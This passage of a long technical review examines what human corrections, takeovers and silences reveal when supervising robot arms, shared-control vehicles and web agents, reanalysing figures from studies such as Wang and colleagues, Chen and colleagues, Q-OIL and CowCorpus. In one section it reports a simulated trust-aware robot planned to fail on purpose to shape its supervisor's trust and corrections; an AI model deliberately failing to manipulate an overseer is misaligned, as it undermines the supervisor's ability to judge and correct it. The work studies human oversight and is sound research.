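For the weak robot, f × m is 0.75 × 0.113, or 0.085, and the other term is 0.25 × 0.98, or 0.245. The result is 26 percent, more than six times the published figure. The same calculation for the competent robot gives 1 percent.

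The difference in averaging can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues calculated a rate for each person and then took the mean, while the formula pools all the trials. The mean for the weak robot would be lowest if a few people had never corrected the arm and everyone else had caught every failure. Even then it would be about 8 percent.

The correction counts don't match either. An appendix lists 539 for the competent robot and 1,411 for the weak one, but the published rates imply about 608 and 1,287. Both problems almost disappear if someone accidentally swapped the "high competency" and "low competency" labels on two measures, the share of failures that people missed and the share of uncorrected trials that were failures.

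| Quantity | Published | Implied by published rates | Published, labels exchanged | Implied, labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, competent robot | 539 | 608 | 539 | 567 |
| Corrections, weak robot | 1,411 | 1,287 | 1,411 | 1,409 |
| Failures among uncorrected trials, competent robot | 7.1% | 1% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials, weak robot | 4.1% | 26% | 7.1% | 7.9% |

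The researchers repeated their analysis without the first eight trials and got similar results. With those trials removed, the exchanged labels imply that 3.0 percent of the competent robot's uncorrected trials were failures, and 4.0 percent of the weak robot's. The published figures, also exchanged, are 3.1 and 4.0 percent.

The paper doesn't mention an exchange of labels, which is an inference from this arithmetic. If the inference is right, people missed 11.3 percent of the competent robot's failures and 2.8 percent of the weak robot's, as the researchers had predicted. The result for needless corrections would stand, because exchanging those labels as well makes the counts fit worse. People would then have judged the competent robot less accurately in both respects. That is plausible, because they stepped in with more of its path left, when it was harder to tell where the arm would end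 up, and its failures were rare enough to surprise them.

### How much silence is worth

Silence was informative in this experiment whichever version of the rates is correct. Without corrections, the weak robot would have failed in 75 percent of all trials. Among the trials that nobody corrected, it failed in 26 percent by the published rates, or about 8 percent with the labels exchanged. For the competent robot, the failure rate fell from 25 percent to 1 or 4 percent, depending on the version.

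In both versions, silence over all 64 trials is less reliable for the weak robot, because it fails more often and people have more failures to miss. This is the opposite of the paper's advice. The difference may not last, since the paper found no significant difference after leaving out the first eight trials. People also missed more failures in the first half of the experiment than in the second. An engineer who uses Spencer and colleagues' method, which labels silent periods as good enough, would therefore want to estimate the robot's failure rate and know roughly how long the supervisor has worked with the robot.

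These participants had one robot to watch, no other work and the promise of payment if they succeeded. Supervisors often have other tasks as well. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes people who supervise a mobile robot arm while also tracking a target. Its model uses their trust in the robot and their engagement in the tracking to predict whether they will intervene. When a busy supervisor doesn't intervene, the reason may be attention to the target more than approval of what the arm is doing.

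Supervisors may also wait for the robot to ask for help. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, most of the 27 participants preferred a robot that explicitly requests help, and this preference was especially common among novices. If a robot has no way of asking, a supervisor with this preference may say nothing because she thinks it doesn't need help.

### Novices and experts in a tunnel

In each of the four recordings that Jiang and colleagues showed, the robot got stuck at a point the researchers had chosen, such as a dead end or a narrow passage. People intervened by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to, which ended the recording. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got stuck.

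Only 5 of the participants were experts, compared with 11 novices and 11 intermediate operators, so the finding that novices stepped in earlier than both other groups is weak evidence about experts in general. The analysis also treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four of them. The choice of tunnel accounted for about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did, so the robot's situation mattered more than the supervisor's expertise.

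The participants' explanations suggest that most of the difference came from expectations. Novices reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. Experts knew that the robot often freed itself and gave it time to do so. One expert who stepped in said later that the robot would probably have recovered if given a little more time. An intermediate operator described a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. This rule is reasonable for the present robot, but it would become a habit if the operator kept following it after engineers improved the robot's recovery software.

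The novices' early interventions didn't help much. The researchers ran each simulation forward from the waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would then explore. After a novice intervened, the robot didn't cover a significantly different area than it did alone, but it covered more after an intermediate or expert intervened. An algorithm that treated the novices' timing as a sign of failure would therefore penalize stretches from which the robot might have recovered by itself.

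Weighting corrections by the operator's confidence would make this worse. Of the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A learner that relied on these ratings would give the intermediates' interventions less weight than the novices', even though the intermediates' were more useful.

In one recording, the robot mistakenly drove back into a tunnel it had already explored when a shorter, unexplored one was available. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Some of the others may never have seen it, because it happened late and the recording stopped at a participant's first intervention. The robot was also still moving at that point, with no stall or collision to alert anyone, and supervisors who watch for signs of difficulty can easily miss an inefficient route.

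### Corrections as a sign of trust

Some researchers treat interventions mainly as evidence of trust, which they usually define as the supervisor's belief that the machine will do its job. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a trust model based on this idea in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself.

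An intervention always scores 0. If she lets the robot continue, success scores 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, while failure scores 0, −4 and −9. Let b be her belief that the robot will succeed. The probability that she lets it continue is

S( b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure ),

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In the version with trust, b rises or falls with a trust score between 1 and 7, which goes up when the robot succeeds and down when it fails. The table shows what the formula predicts for two invented values of b.

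| Object | Chance that she steps in if b is 0.9 | Chance that she steps in if b is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 29% | 35% |
| Can | 20% | 60% |
| Glass | 14% | 86% |

A supervisor's behaviour reveals a lot about what she believes when the robot is dealing with the glass, but almost nothing when it is dealing with a bottle, because little depends on the bottle. The participants behaved in much the same way, leaving the bottles to the robot even when their trust was low and tending to take the glass themselves unless they trusted the robot more. So if a supervisor doesn't intervene when the stakes are low, an engineer can't conclude that she would let the same robot handle something fragile.

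To test the model, Chen and colleagues compared two robots that cleared the same objects in a different order. One began with the glass, which was worth the most points. The other used the trust model, so it began with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants intervened on the glass 31 percent less often with the second robot. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they did so 71 percent less often. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment, so every intervention was unnecessary in hindsight. How often people stopped the same robot from picking up the same glass depended on what they had seen it do before.

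The evidence that trust was the reason is weaker. Average trust over the task didn't differ significantly between the two robots. When the researchers fitted the model to earlier data from 222 people, adding trust improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, only from −156.4 to −153.4. The version with trust has at least three more parameters, and the two versions roughly tie under a common rule that subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) also reports that a model with trust predicts takeovers better than one without it, and that takeovers become less likely as trust rises.

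The same performance may not change everyone's trust in the same way. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of search robots. Participants used a slider to choose how far the robots spread out, which made the search faster but less likely to detect survivors. In its simplest form, the researchers' model is

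new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + a constant,

with different values of A, B and the constant for good and bad performance. This allows trust to fall quickly and recover slowly. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each individual, to clusters of people whose trust changed in similar ways, and to everyone together. If the values of A and B differ between two supervisors, they may differ in how readily they step in even after watching the same robot for the same time.

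All these models predict that people intervene less as their trust grows. This fits Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, in which an operator who expects the robot to make room hardly ever steps in, but is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that people interfered more with the successes of a competent robot. The difference may be due to what people could see. At the table, they had to decide while the robot was reaching for an object, before any sign of a slip, so they could rely only on its past record. In the shape task, they could compare the arm's path with the correct hole, and a good record may have made small deviations stand out.

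A robot with a trust model can also change the corrections it receives. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten and allowed it to fail on purpose. If the simulated person seemed too trusting, the robot's best plan was to drop the bottles first, so that the person would be wary enough to take the glass herself. An engineer who studied the log without knowing this plan would misread both the failures and the intervention.

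### Two parties on one steering wheel

In shared control, people can make corrections because they expected a different path, even when nothing is going wrong. In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel or joystick that the person is holding. If the person and the motor steer for different paths, they push against each other, which engineers call a conflict. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues write in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (2018) that such conflicts are one reason drivers reject these systems.

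The driver and the motor may disagree only about the line through a bend. Suppose the motor follows the middle of the lane and the driver likes to enter bends closer to the outside edge. Both paths are safe, but she has to push throughout the bend to keep to hers. The log will show a long, forceful correction, and an algorithm that takes force as a sign of urgency would wrongly treat her preference as urgent.

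Scholtens and colleagues tested a controller that follows a path closer to the one drivers intend to take into a curve, and that applies some of its force in anticipation of the road ahead instead of waiting for the car to stray. In a driving simulator, it produced 2.3 times fewer conflicts than its predecessor and reduced the force drivers applied by a factor of 3.2. The researchers credit both changes, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the conflict was about the path alone.

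De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) came closer to separating them in *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*. Twelve people repeated a movement task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a guiding force. At first, the force guided them along either the centre line or the path they had taken when working alone. In some versions this guiding path stayed fixed, and in others it moved after each attempt towards the path the person had just taken.

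Fixed guidance along people's own paths led to fewer conflicts than guidance along the centre line did, so the choice of path had caused part of the earlier conflict. Some conflict remained because people changed their paths when guided. Guidance that adapted after each attempt reduced conflicts whichever path it started from. A person's usual path is therefore not entirely a fixed habit. If engineers record it during manual driving and program it into the car, it may already be out of date on the first assisted drive.

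### Giving up performance to keep control

Some people resist help even when it would take them where they want to go. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tune the assistance they received from a robot arm. The arm combined two commands as

(1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command,

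where α is 0 if the person has full control and 1 if the robot does. It rose as the robot became more confident about which object the person was reaching for. Between tasks, participants asked for "more" or "less" help, and a researcher adjusted how early and how strongly α rose. Everyone settled on a setting they liked, but some chose to keep more control than would have given the best performance.

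Such people may be protecting their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions are causing what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured this feeling in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Twenty-four people guided an arm towards objects with a joystick while the researchers changed α without telling them its value. As the robot contributed more, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control. Across the trials, the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52.

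In another part of the study, participants could set α themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. In 54 percent of trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, and in two thirds the participant didn't touch the dial during the trial. People may have wanted an equal split, but Collier and colleagues think that the starting position may have influenced them and that the dial may have been too much trouble to use during a task. An untouched dial, like an uncorrected robot, therefore doesn't clearly show what the person wants. The participants came from a university's research pool, and the researchers warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently.

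Still, earlier work with disabled users suggests the same. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which those who steered an arm by hand were more satisfied on average than those whose arm worked autonomously, although steering took much more effort. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user of a wheelchair-mounted arm who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. It also notes that operating these arms increases people's independence, which they value. An algorithm that took this user's long manual sessions as evidence of a failing robot would misinterpret them.

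A wish for control might also be part of someone's personality. People have an internal locus of control if they believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, cite a study in which people with a strongly internal locus gave a robot the most commands and often came into conflict with it. In their own experiment, with 20 people driving a simulated rescue robot, locus of control didn't predict how often people switched between manual and autonomous driving, or how long they let the robot drive itself, which was more than three quarters of the time on average. However, 16 of the 20 had a strongly internal locus, so there was little variation to test.

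When both the operator and the robot in the experiment could switch modes, operators who felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions switched less often (correlation −0.66). Some interventions may therefore come from confusion about what the robot is doing, and engineers could reduce these by improving the display, without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Habit or a wish for control

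A driver who always takes over from the machine at the same bend may be used to a particular path, act out of routine, or enjoy driving. The log entry is the same in each case, but how the driver would respond to changes in the machine depends on the reason.

| Change | Usual path | Routine takeover | Wish for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine copies her path exactly | Corrections stop | Corrections continue | Corrections continue |
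| She chooses what it does, and it then acts alone | Corrections stop only if she chooses her path | Corrections continue | Corrections become rarer |
| She gains a lot by leaving it alone | Corrections continue if the path is a habit | Corrections continue | Corrections stop at some price |

Copying the supervisor's path is the easiest of these tests to run. De Jonge and colleagues did a similar experiment, but measured conflicts instead of takeovers. Because people may change their path under guidance, the machine should keep adapting for several attempts before we conclude that the remaining corrections have another cause.

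*Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) supports the prediction about choice. Participants rated their sense of agency for household robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed preserved it well, even though the robot then acted by itself. How much in control people felt also depended on whether a third party was involved in programming or operating the robot. So a robot may be able to satisfy someone who wants control by letting her decide what it does, even if she doesn't operate it directly.

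Gopinath and colleagues mention earlier studies in which users accepted a loss of control only in return for a significant improvement in performance. Anyone who accepts such a trade has a preference, however strongly she objects to smaller improvements, because a habit, as defined here, would persist even when the improvement was significant.

Some people don't change under any of these conditions. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* describes a robot that guides people towards a better strategy, sometimes against their own preference, and distinguishes adaptable people from stubborn ones. The robot can then tell whether guidance will work, but not whether a stubborn person has a habit, a strong preference or a safety limit.

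High stakes can make it especially hard to tell a preference for control from a safety limit. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, people wanted significantly more control in high-risk tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. A habit wouldn't depend on the risk, so habit can't be the whole explanation. But a parent may take over because she likes to be in charge when something matters, or because she won't accept any chance that the robot picks up the peanut butter. Removing every unsafe ingredient from the kitchen would help distinguish these motives. If she then lets the robot make the snack, she was probably protecting a safety limit, and if she still takes over, she probably wants control itself.

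## Stalled progress, delay and imprecision in corrections of robot arms

In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, experienced operators waited to see whether a stuck robot would free itself. People who supervise robot arms also seem to judge a stretch of behaviour more than any single action. *Q-OIL*, by Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence, as it checked several common assumptions about corrections against real takeovers.

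### What 24 training runs showed

Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The arm was still learning, so it often went wrong. Participants watched it from two camera angles and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in every direction. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

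To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value function as a yardstick. The arm earns a reward only when it completes the task, and each step of delay reduces that reward by 1 percent. The value of a state is therefore roughly

V = 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of steps that a good policy would still need. A state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61.

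The arm's actions looked almost as good at takeovers as at other times, but the change in V over the preceding steps was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. The paper describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the arm was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do so, the result partly shows that people followed instructions.

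By the same measure, many corrections were poor. The person's action had a higher value than the arm's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant, when chance alone would give 50 percent. Of the stretches under human control, 83 percent made slower progress than an expert would, and 30 percent left the arm further from success than before. These results weaken the premise, common to most of the learning methods described earlier, that a correction improves on what it replaces.

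Teegavarapu and colleagues also divided the time the task would take after a given action by the time it would take after the best one. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. Both figures look too high. The measure assumes perfect behaviour after the action, so a small wrong movement 50 steps from the goal should add a step or two, giving a ratio of about 1.04. Moments close to the goal or dropped objects may dominate the averages, or the value function may be unreliable in states that the reference policy seldom reached.

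Some corrections that looked bad may have been good moves in a different plan. In the states where people had taken over, the fully trained arm preferred other actions, and the value function used to judge the corrections rated those actions higher. But both the people and the trained arm usually succeeded, so the researchers think they were often taking different routes, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A value function trained mostly on one route could underrate the other. Mixing the two routes can still hurt a robot that copies corrections, because a gripper that aims halfway between the two grasps may miss the object.

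### A simulated supervisor who watches progress

Engineers often test learning algorithms on simulated supervisors, because real ones are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that looks at recent progress. Its chance of intervening at step t is

α if V(t) − V(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise.

Here k is the number of steps the supervisor looks back, and δ is the threshold for the change in value. The researchers searched for the values that best predicted real interventions and chose k = 9 and δ = −0.158 for all tasks and people. They list α as 0.599 and β as 0.377.

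In the invented sequence below, the arm carries a can towards its goal until step 9, holds still for nine steps and then lets the can slip.

| Step | Value now | Value nine steps earlier | Change | Chance of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.377 |
| 18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.377 |
| 21 | 0.55 | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.377 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.66 | −0.18 | 0.599 |

The simulated supervisor does not intervene when the arm stands still, because a change of 0 is above the threshold. The researchers write that people intervene when progress stalls, but with their fitted threshold only a large setback triggers an intervention. Even for an arm that is about to succeed, a fall of 0.158 means that it has ended up about 17 steps further from the goal within nine steps. Backing away at normal speed would add only nine steps, so something worse has to happen, such as dropping the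 can.

The value of β is also puzzling. If the simulated supervisor decided afresh at every step, a chance of 0.377 would make her take over within five steps nine times out of ten, even when nothing was wrong. Real people intervened far less often, so the listed figures probably don't apply to single steps.

The researchers tested the model in two ways. They first measured how well it predicted when real people would intervene, and compared it with two other models. One reacts to the quality of the current action, and the other intervenes at random, as often as people do. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted.

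| Simulated supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Looking back over nine steps helps the model predict interventions. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 29 percent of all moments. People intervened in only 17.5 percent of the flagged moments and in about 5 percent of the others. The paper describes the data used to choose k and δ as held out, and describes the test data the same way. If they were the same data, the test overstates how well the model predicts interventions.

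The other test asked whether the simulated supervisor would lead engineers to the same conclusions as real ones. Four people supervised 48 runs in which six learning algorithms practised two of the tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. They then repeated the exercise with each simulated supervisor and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)],

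where d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks and n is the number of algorithms. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The supervisor who watches progress reproduced the human ranking exactly, for a ρ of 1. A random ordering would do that one time in 720. The other two simulated supervisors produced different rankings, and the one that reacts to the current action made HG-DAgger look better than it was with real people.

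The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method and two others learned almost nothing in the time available, so the order of those two may have been due to chance. Stronger support for the general idea comes from a real arm, where Wang and Fitzgerald found that corrections were easiest to predict by assuming that the arm's behaviour had been getting steadily worse.

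### Nothing to break

None of the three tasks was dangerous. The cube, the can and the nut existed only on a screen, nobody stood near the arm, and a failed attempt wasted only a little time. The study therefore shows what people correct when there is no danger, but not how often corrections reflect safety limits when there is.

A model in which supervisors intervene only when progress stalls would miss some safety corrections. The delivery robot in the corridor makes excellent progress until it touches the resident, so the value of its state keeps rising and the model predicts no intervention. Real operators would presumably step in much sooner. Researchers could test this by placing a wine glass beside the arm's fastest route. If people took over while the value was still rising, lack of progress could not be the reason.

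Teegavarapu and colleagues later worked with physical robots, where a wrong movement could do damage. In their single-arm tests, they clipped every commanded movement to a box of permitted positions, so the safety limit came from the engineers and the arm didn't have to learn it from corrections.

### Treating a correction as a hint

Because corrections were often imperfect, the researchers designed an algorithm, also called Q-OIL, that uses them as hints about what to try. It gives the robot a small bonus for each step in which a person is in control, which encourages the robot to explore actions similar to the person's. The robot also copies the person's actions to a limited extent, but it can abandon them if it finds others that earn more reward.

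The difficulty is that a bonus for being corrected could teach the robot to get into trouble. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps two value estimates, which it trains towards different targets:

- Task estimate: reward + 0.99 × task estimate for the next step
- Optimistic estimate: reward + bonus + 0.99 × task estimate for the next step

The robot prefers actions with a high optimistic estimate. Both targets look ahead using the task estimate, which contains no bonuses.

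Suppose the robot gets stuck and a person then steers it for 20 steps. The bonus is 0.025 per step, the figure the researchers used in simulation, and finishing the task is worth 1. With a single estimate, the value of the robot's last action before the takeover would include all 20 bonuses, about 0.45 after discounting, so getting stuck would look almost half as good as finishing the task. With two estimates, the bonuses raise the value of only the steps under human control, not the action that led to the takeover.

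Experiments in simulation support this. When the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, the version with two estimates performed about equally well at every value, while the version with one got worse as the bonus grew. The bonus also has less influence as the robot improves, because people step in less often and the corrected steps become a smaller share of its experience.

On two physical tasks for a two-armed robot, Q-OIL beat the strongest alternative. It fitted a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50 percent of 30 attempts, while the alternative never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70 percent of 10 attempts, compared with 30 percent for the alternative. These samples are small, but Q-OIL also did well in simulation, where the results suggest that its advantage comes from handling imperfect supervision. HG-DAgger's plain copying was competitive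 when the simulated supervisor was flawless, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the supervisor was weakest.

The approach depends on the task reward covering everything that matters. If someone steers an arm around a laptop but the reward counts only whether the cup arrives, the robot may take a shorter route over the keyboard once the bonus has lost its influence. Q-OIL is therefore poorly suited to a supervisor who is enforcing a limit that the reward leaves out, though it works well for one who is helping a clumsy robot.

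### Noticing, waiting and acting

Slow reactions could also explain the link between takeovers and falling progress. If people judge single actions but need nine steps to respond, the current action may look ordinary by the time they take over, while the value has fallen over the last nine steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention that corrections can lag behind the robot's behaviour. Checking whether action quality several steps earlier predicts takeovers would help to separate slow reactions from a judgement about progress.

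Part of the delay can be deliberate. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to tell a two-armed robot which object to put on which plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot had eyes on a screen, and in half of the trials the eyes also showed a reflection of whatever it was looking at. Before moving an object to the wrong plate, the robot looked at that plate. A few people used this clue to stop it about ten seconds earlier than people did without the reflections, but on average the reflections made the stop only 1.2 seconds earlier.

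Most people seemed to notice when the robot looked at the wrong plate, but they waited until its arm moved to say "stop". This was the researchers' impression from watching them, since the study didn't measure when anyone noticed. Waiting was reasonable, because a robot might look at a plate for many reasons. An algorithm that dates the mistake a fraction of a second before the word "stop" would miss most of the time when the person already had doubts.

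Studies of people's visible reactions to robot errors report very different delays. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), reactions began on average 0.02 seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as the start of the error, with a standard deviation of 2.21 seconds. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), which studied robot errors outside the laboratory, reports an average delay of 18.81 seconds and a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. The wide spread suggests that a few very slow reactions raised the average. Both studies counted reactions in general, such as saying "oh no", and people may react without correcting anything. Engineers therefore can't take a standard delay from this research and subtract it from every log.

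In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) examined what robots learn from late corrections. They give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor waits until just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree but may not learn how to stay on the path. They trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on either prompt or late corrections, using equal amounts of data. A program acted as the supervisor so that they could control the delay. The humanoid scored 4,165 points on average after prompt corrections and 3,343 after late ones. Its runs also ended early about three times as often after late corrections.

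Human experts supervised simulated cars in the same study. The researchers asked them to tolerate more as the cars improved, but the experts also intervened late for other reasons. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by asking the experts to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the end of the run). Their algorithm uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If an expert took over at level 3, the algorithm ranks the stretch before that takeover as worse than any stretch that an expert tolerated while applying level 3 or a stricter standard. It does not rank the stretch before a level 1 takeover against a stretch tolerated at level 3, because the tolerated stretch may have been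 just as bad.

On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. Cars trained with Spencer and colleagues' method did so in every run. That method treats uncorrected driving as approved, so when corrections come late it counts some bad driving as good. The differences were much smaller at a roundabout and a junction. Replacing the experts' answers with the requested level of tolerance raised the failure rate on the motorway from 34 to 58 percent, so the experts' own estimates of their lateness were useful, even on a four-level scale.

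### What a push changes by accident

People who correct an arm by hand make a different kind of error, because they can't easily change one aspect of its motion without changing others. Bajcsy and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2018 paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, that real users' corrections don't isolate exactly what was wrong. The abstract appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

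Their solution is the one-weight-at-a-time rule described earlier, which picks the feature that the push altered most. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a person wants an arm to carry a cup closer to the table but tends to pull it towards her body as well. A robot that updated every weight learned to come closer to her, which she then had to undo. She corrected this robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person made no errors, the two robots behaved identically.

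Suppose each push lowers the weight on height by 0.3, as the person intends, and accidentally lowers the weight on distance from her body by 0.1. After ten pushes, the robot that updates everything has lowered the height weight by 3 and the distance weight by 1. The robot that updates only one weight per push has lowered the height weight by 3 and left the distance weight unchanged. But if the accidental change is larger than the intended one, that robot learns only from the accident.

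Twelve people tried both versions on a real arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm was too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Updating one weight at a time caused fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks. It also brought the final weights closer to the correct ones when both height and angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, however, the arm learned the right height less accurately than it did when updating every weight. Neither version saved people a significant amount of time or force.

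The participants also felt less need to undo earlier corrections when the arm updated one weight at a time. Such repairs make the log harder to interpret. Someone who pushes the cup away from herself because the robot has wrongly learned to come close is responding to the learning algorithm's mistake, and she might never have corrected that distance otherwise. Engineers also can't reliably identify the most precise pushes by their force, because effort and precision were only weakly related in the study by Wang and colleagues.

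### Which errors shrink with more data

Only random variation counts as noise under the definition used here, although engineers often use the word for all of these errors. Random variation is the hardest to measure, because researchers need the same person to face the same situation several times. In the experiment by Krüger and colleagues, each person encountered each kind of mistake only once with each version of the eyes. When the robot chose the wrong plate and its eyes had no reflections, the stop times had a standard deviation of 1.31 seconds, but this combines differences between people with variation within each person. The corrections in *Q-OIL* that failed to improve on the arm's action similarly mix slips of the hand with different routes to the goal.

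If random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of n corrections is about σ / √n. The table applies this to an invented supervisor who pushes an arm downwards.

| Error | In one correction | In the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in timing | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |
| Usual delay before acting | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Random sideways movement | 2 cm | 0.2 cm |
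| Constant pull towards her body | 2 cm | 2 cm |

More data from the same supervisor makes the average more precise, but it remains 0.8 seconds late and 2 centimetres too close to her. A learner can therefore become confident in a wrong estimate. If it is learning a safety limit, the delay places that limit too near the danger.

Adding more supervisors helps with the pull but not the delay. People on different sides of the arm pull it in different directions, so the side effects of their pulls partly cancel. Their delays don't cancel, because hardly anyone corrects a mistake before seeing some sign of it. The engineer has to estimate the delay separately, for example by asking supervisors how late they were, as Zhu and colleagues did.

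More corrections reduce even random error only if the algorithm averages them. The method of Xie and colleagues never restores a limit it has ruled out, so each additional correction is another chance for a mistake to eliminate the true limit.

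## Why people interrupt AI agents on the web and in code

AI agents in browsers and code editors run on large language models and act by clicking, typing, editing files and running commands. People who interrupt these agents often type a message too, so the log may contain the reason for the correction, whereas the log of a push on a robot arm contains only a force and a direction.

### Twenty people and a web agent

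*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* introduces CowCorpus, a set of 400 web tasks that 20 people worked on with an agent. Each person did the same ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choice. A browser extension highlighted each action the agent proposed. People could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over, and the extension logged both the person's and the agent's actions.

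On a standard task, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which is about three times what these averages imply.)

Afterwards, the participants explained why they had intervened:

- The agent made a mistake or got stuck. In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
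- The agent went against what the person wanted. Sometimes it ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100. At other times the person had not mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until the agent acted against it.
- The page was too difficult for the agent, for example because of a dropdown menu or a captcha.
- The person wanted to prevent a mistake, especially one that nobody could undo. People did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

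Only the last of these reasons resembles a safety limit, and even then a person who has restarted a task twice may just not want to restart it again. The researchers don't say how often each reason came up, so the share of interventions in CowCorpus that concerned safety is unknown. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents probably get stuck less often. Participants had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit, so some of the worst runs may be missing.

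The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late they stepped in and whether they gave control back. They used a clustering algorithm that requires the number of groups to be set in advance.

| Style | How often they intervene | When | Do they give control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
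| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The researchers report that these patterns were consistent across tasks. Some of the difference between styles may therefore be habit, though people may also have held the agent to different standards. The takeover style partly reflects how control was measured. Someone who clicks the final button of a task herself is logged as keeping control, even though the agent had no steps left.

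### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers trained language models to predict interventions one step at a time. Each model receives the steps so far, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action. It then outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue. The researchers left out the hands-off group, who never intervened in the data used, and tested the models on 251 steps, including 37 where people had intervened.

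Training raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B from 23.9 to 85.3 percent and that of a smaller model, Llava 8B, from 18.3 to 81.7 percent. These are gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as percent. They are less impressive than they look, because a program that never predicts an intervention is also right 85.3 percent of the time. The counts below follow from the published rates.

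| Model | Accuracy | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that never predicts one | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma before training | 23.9% | 34 | About 190 |
| Gemma after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |
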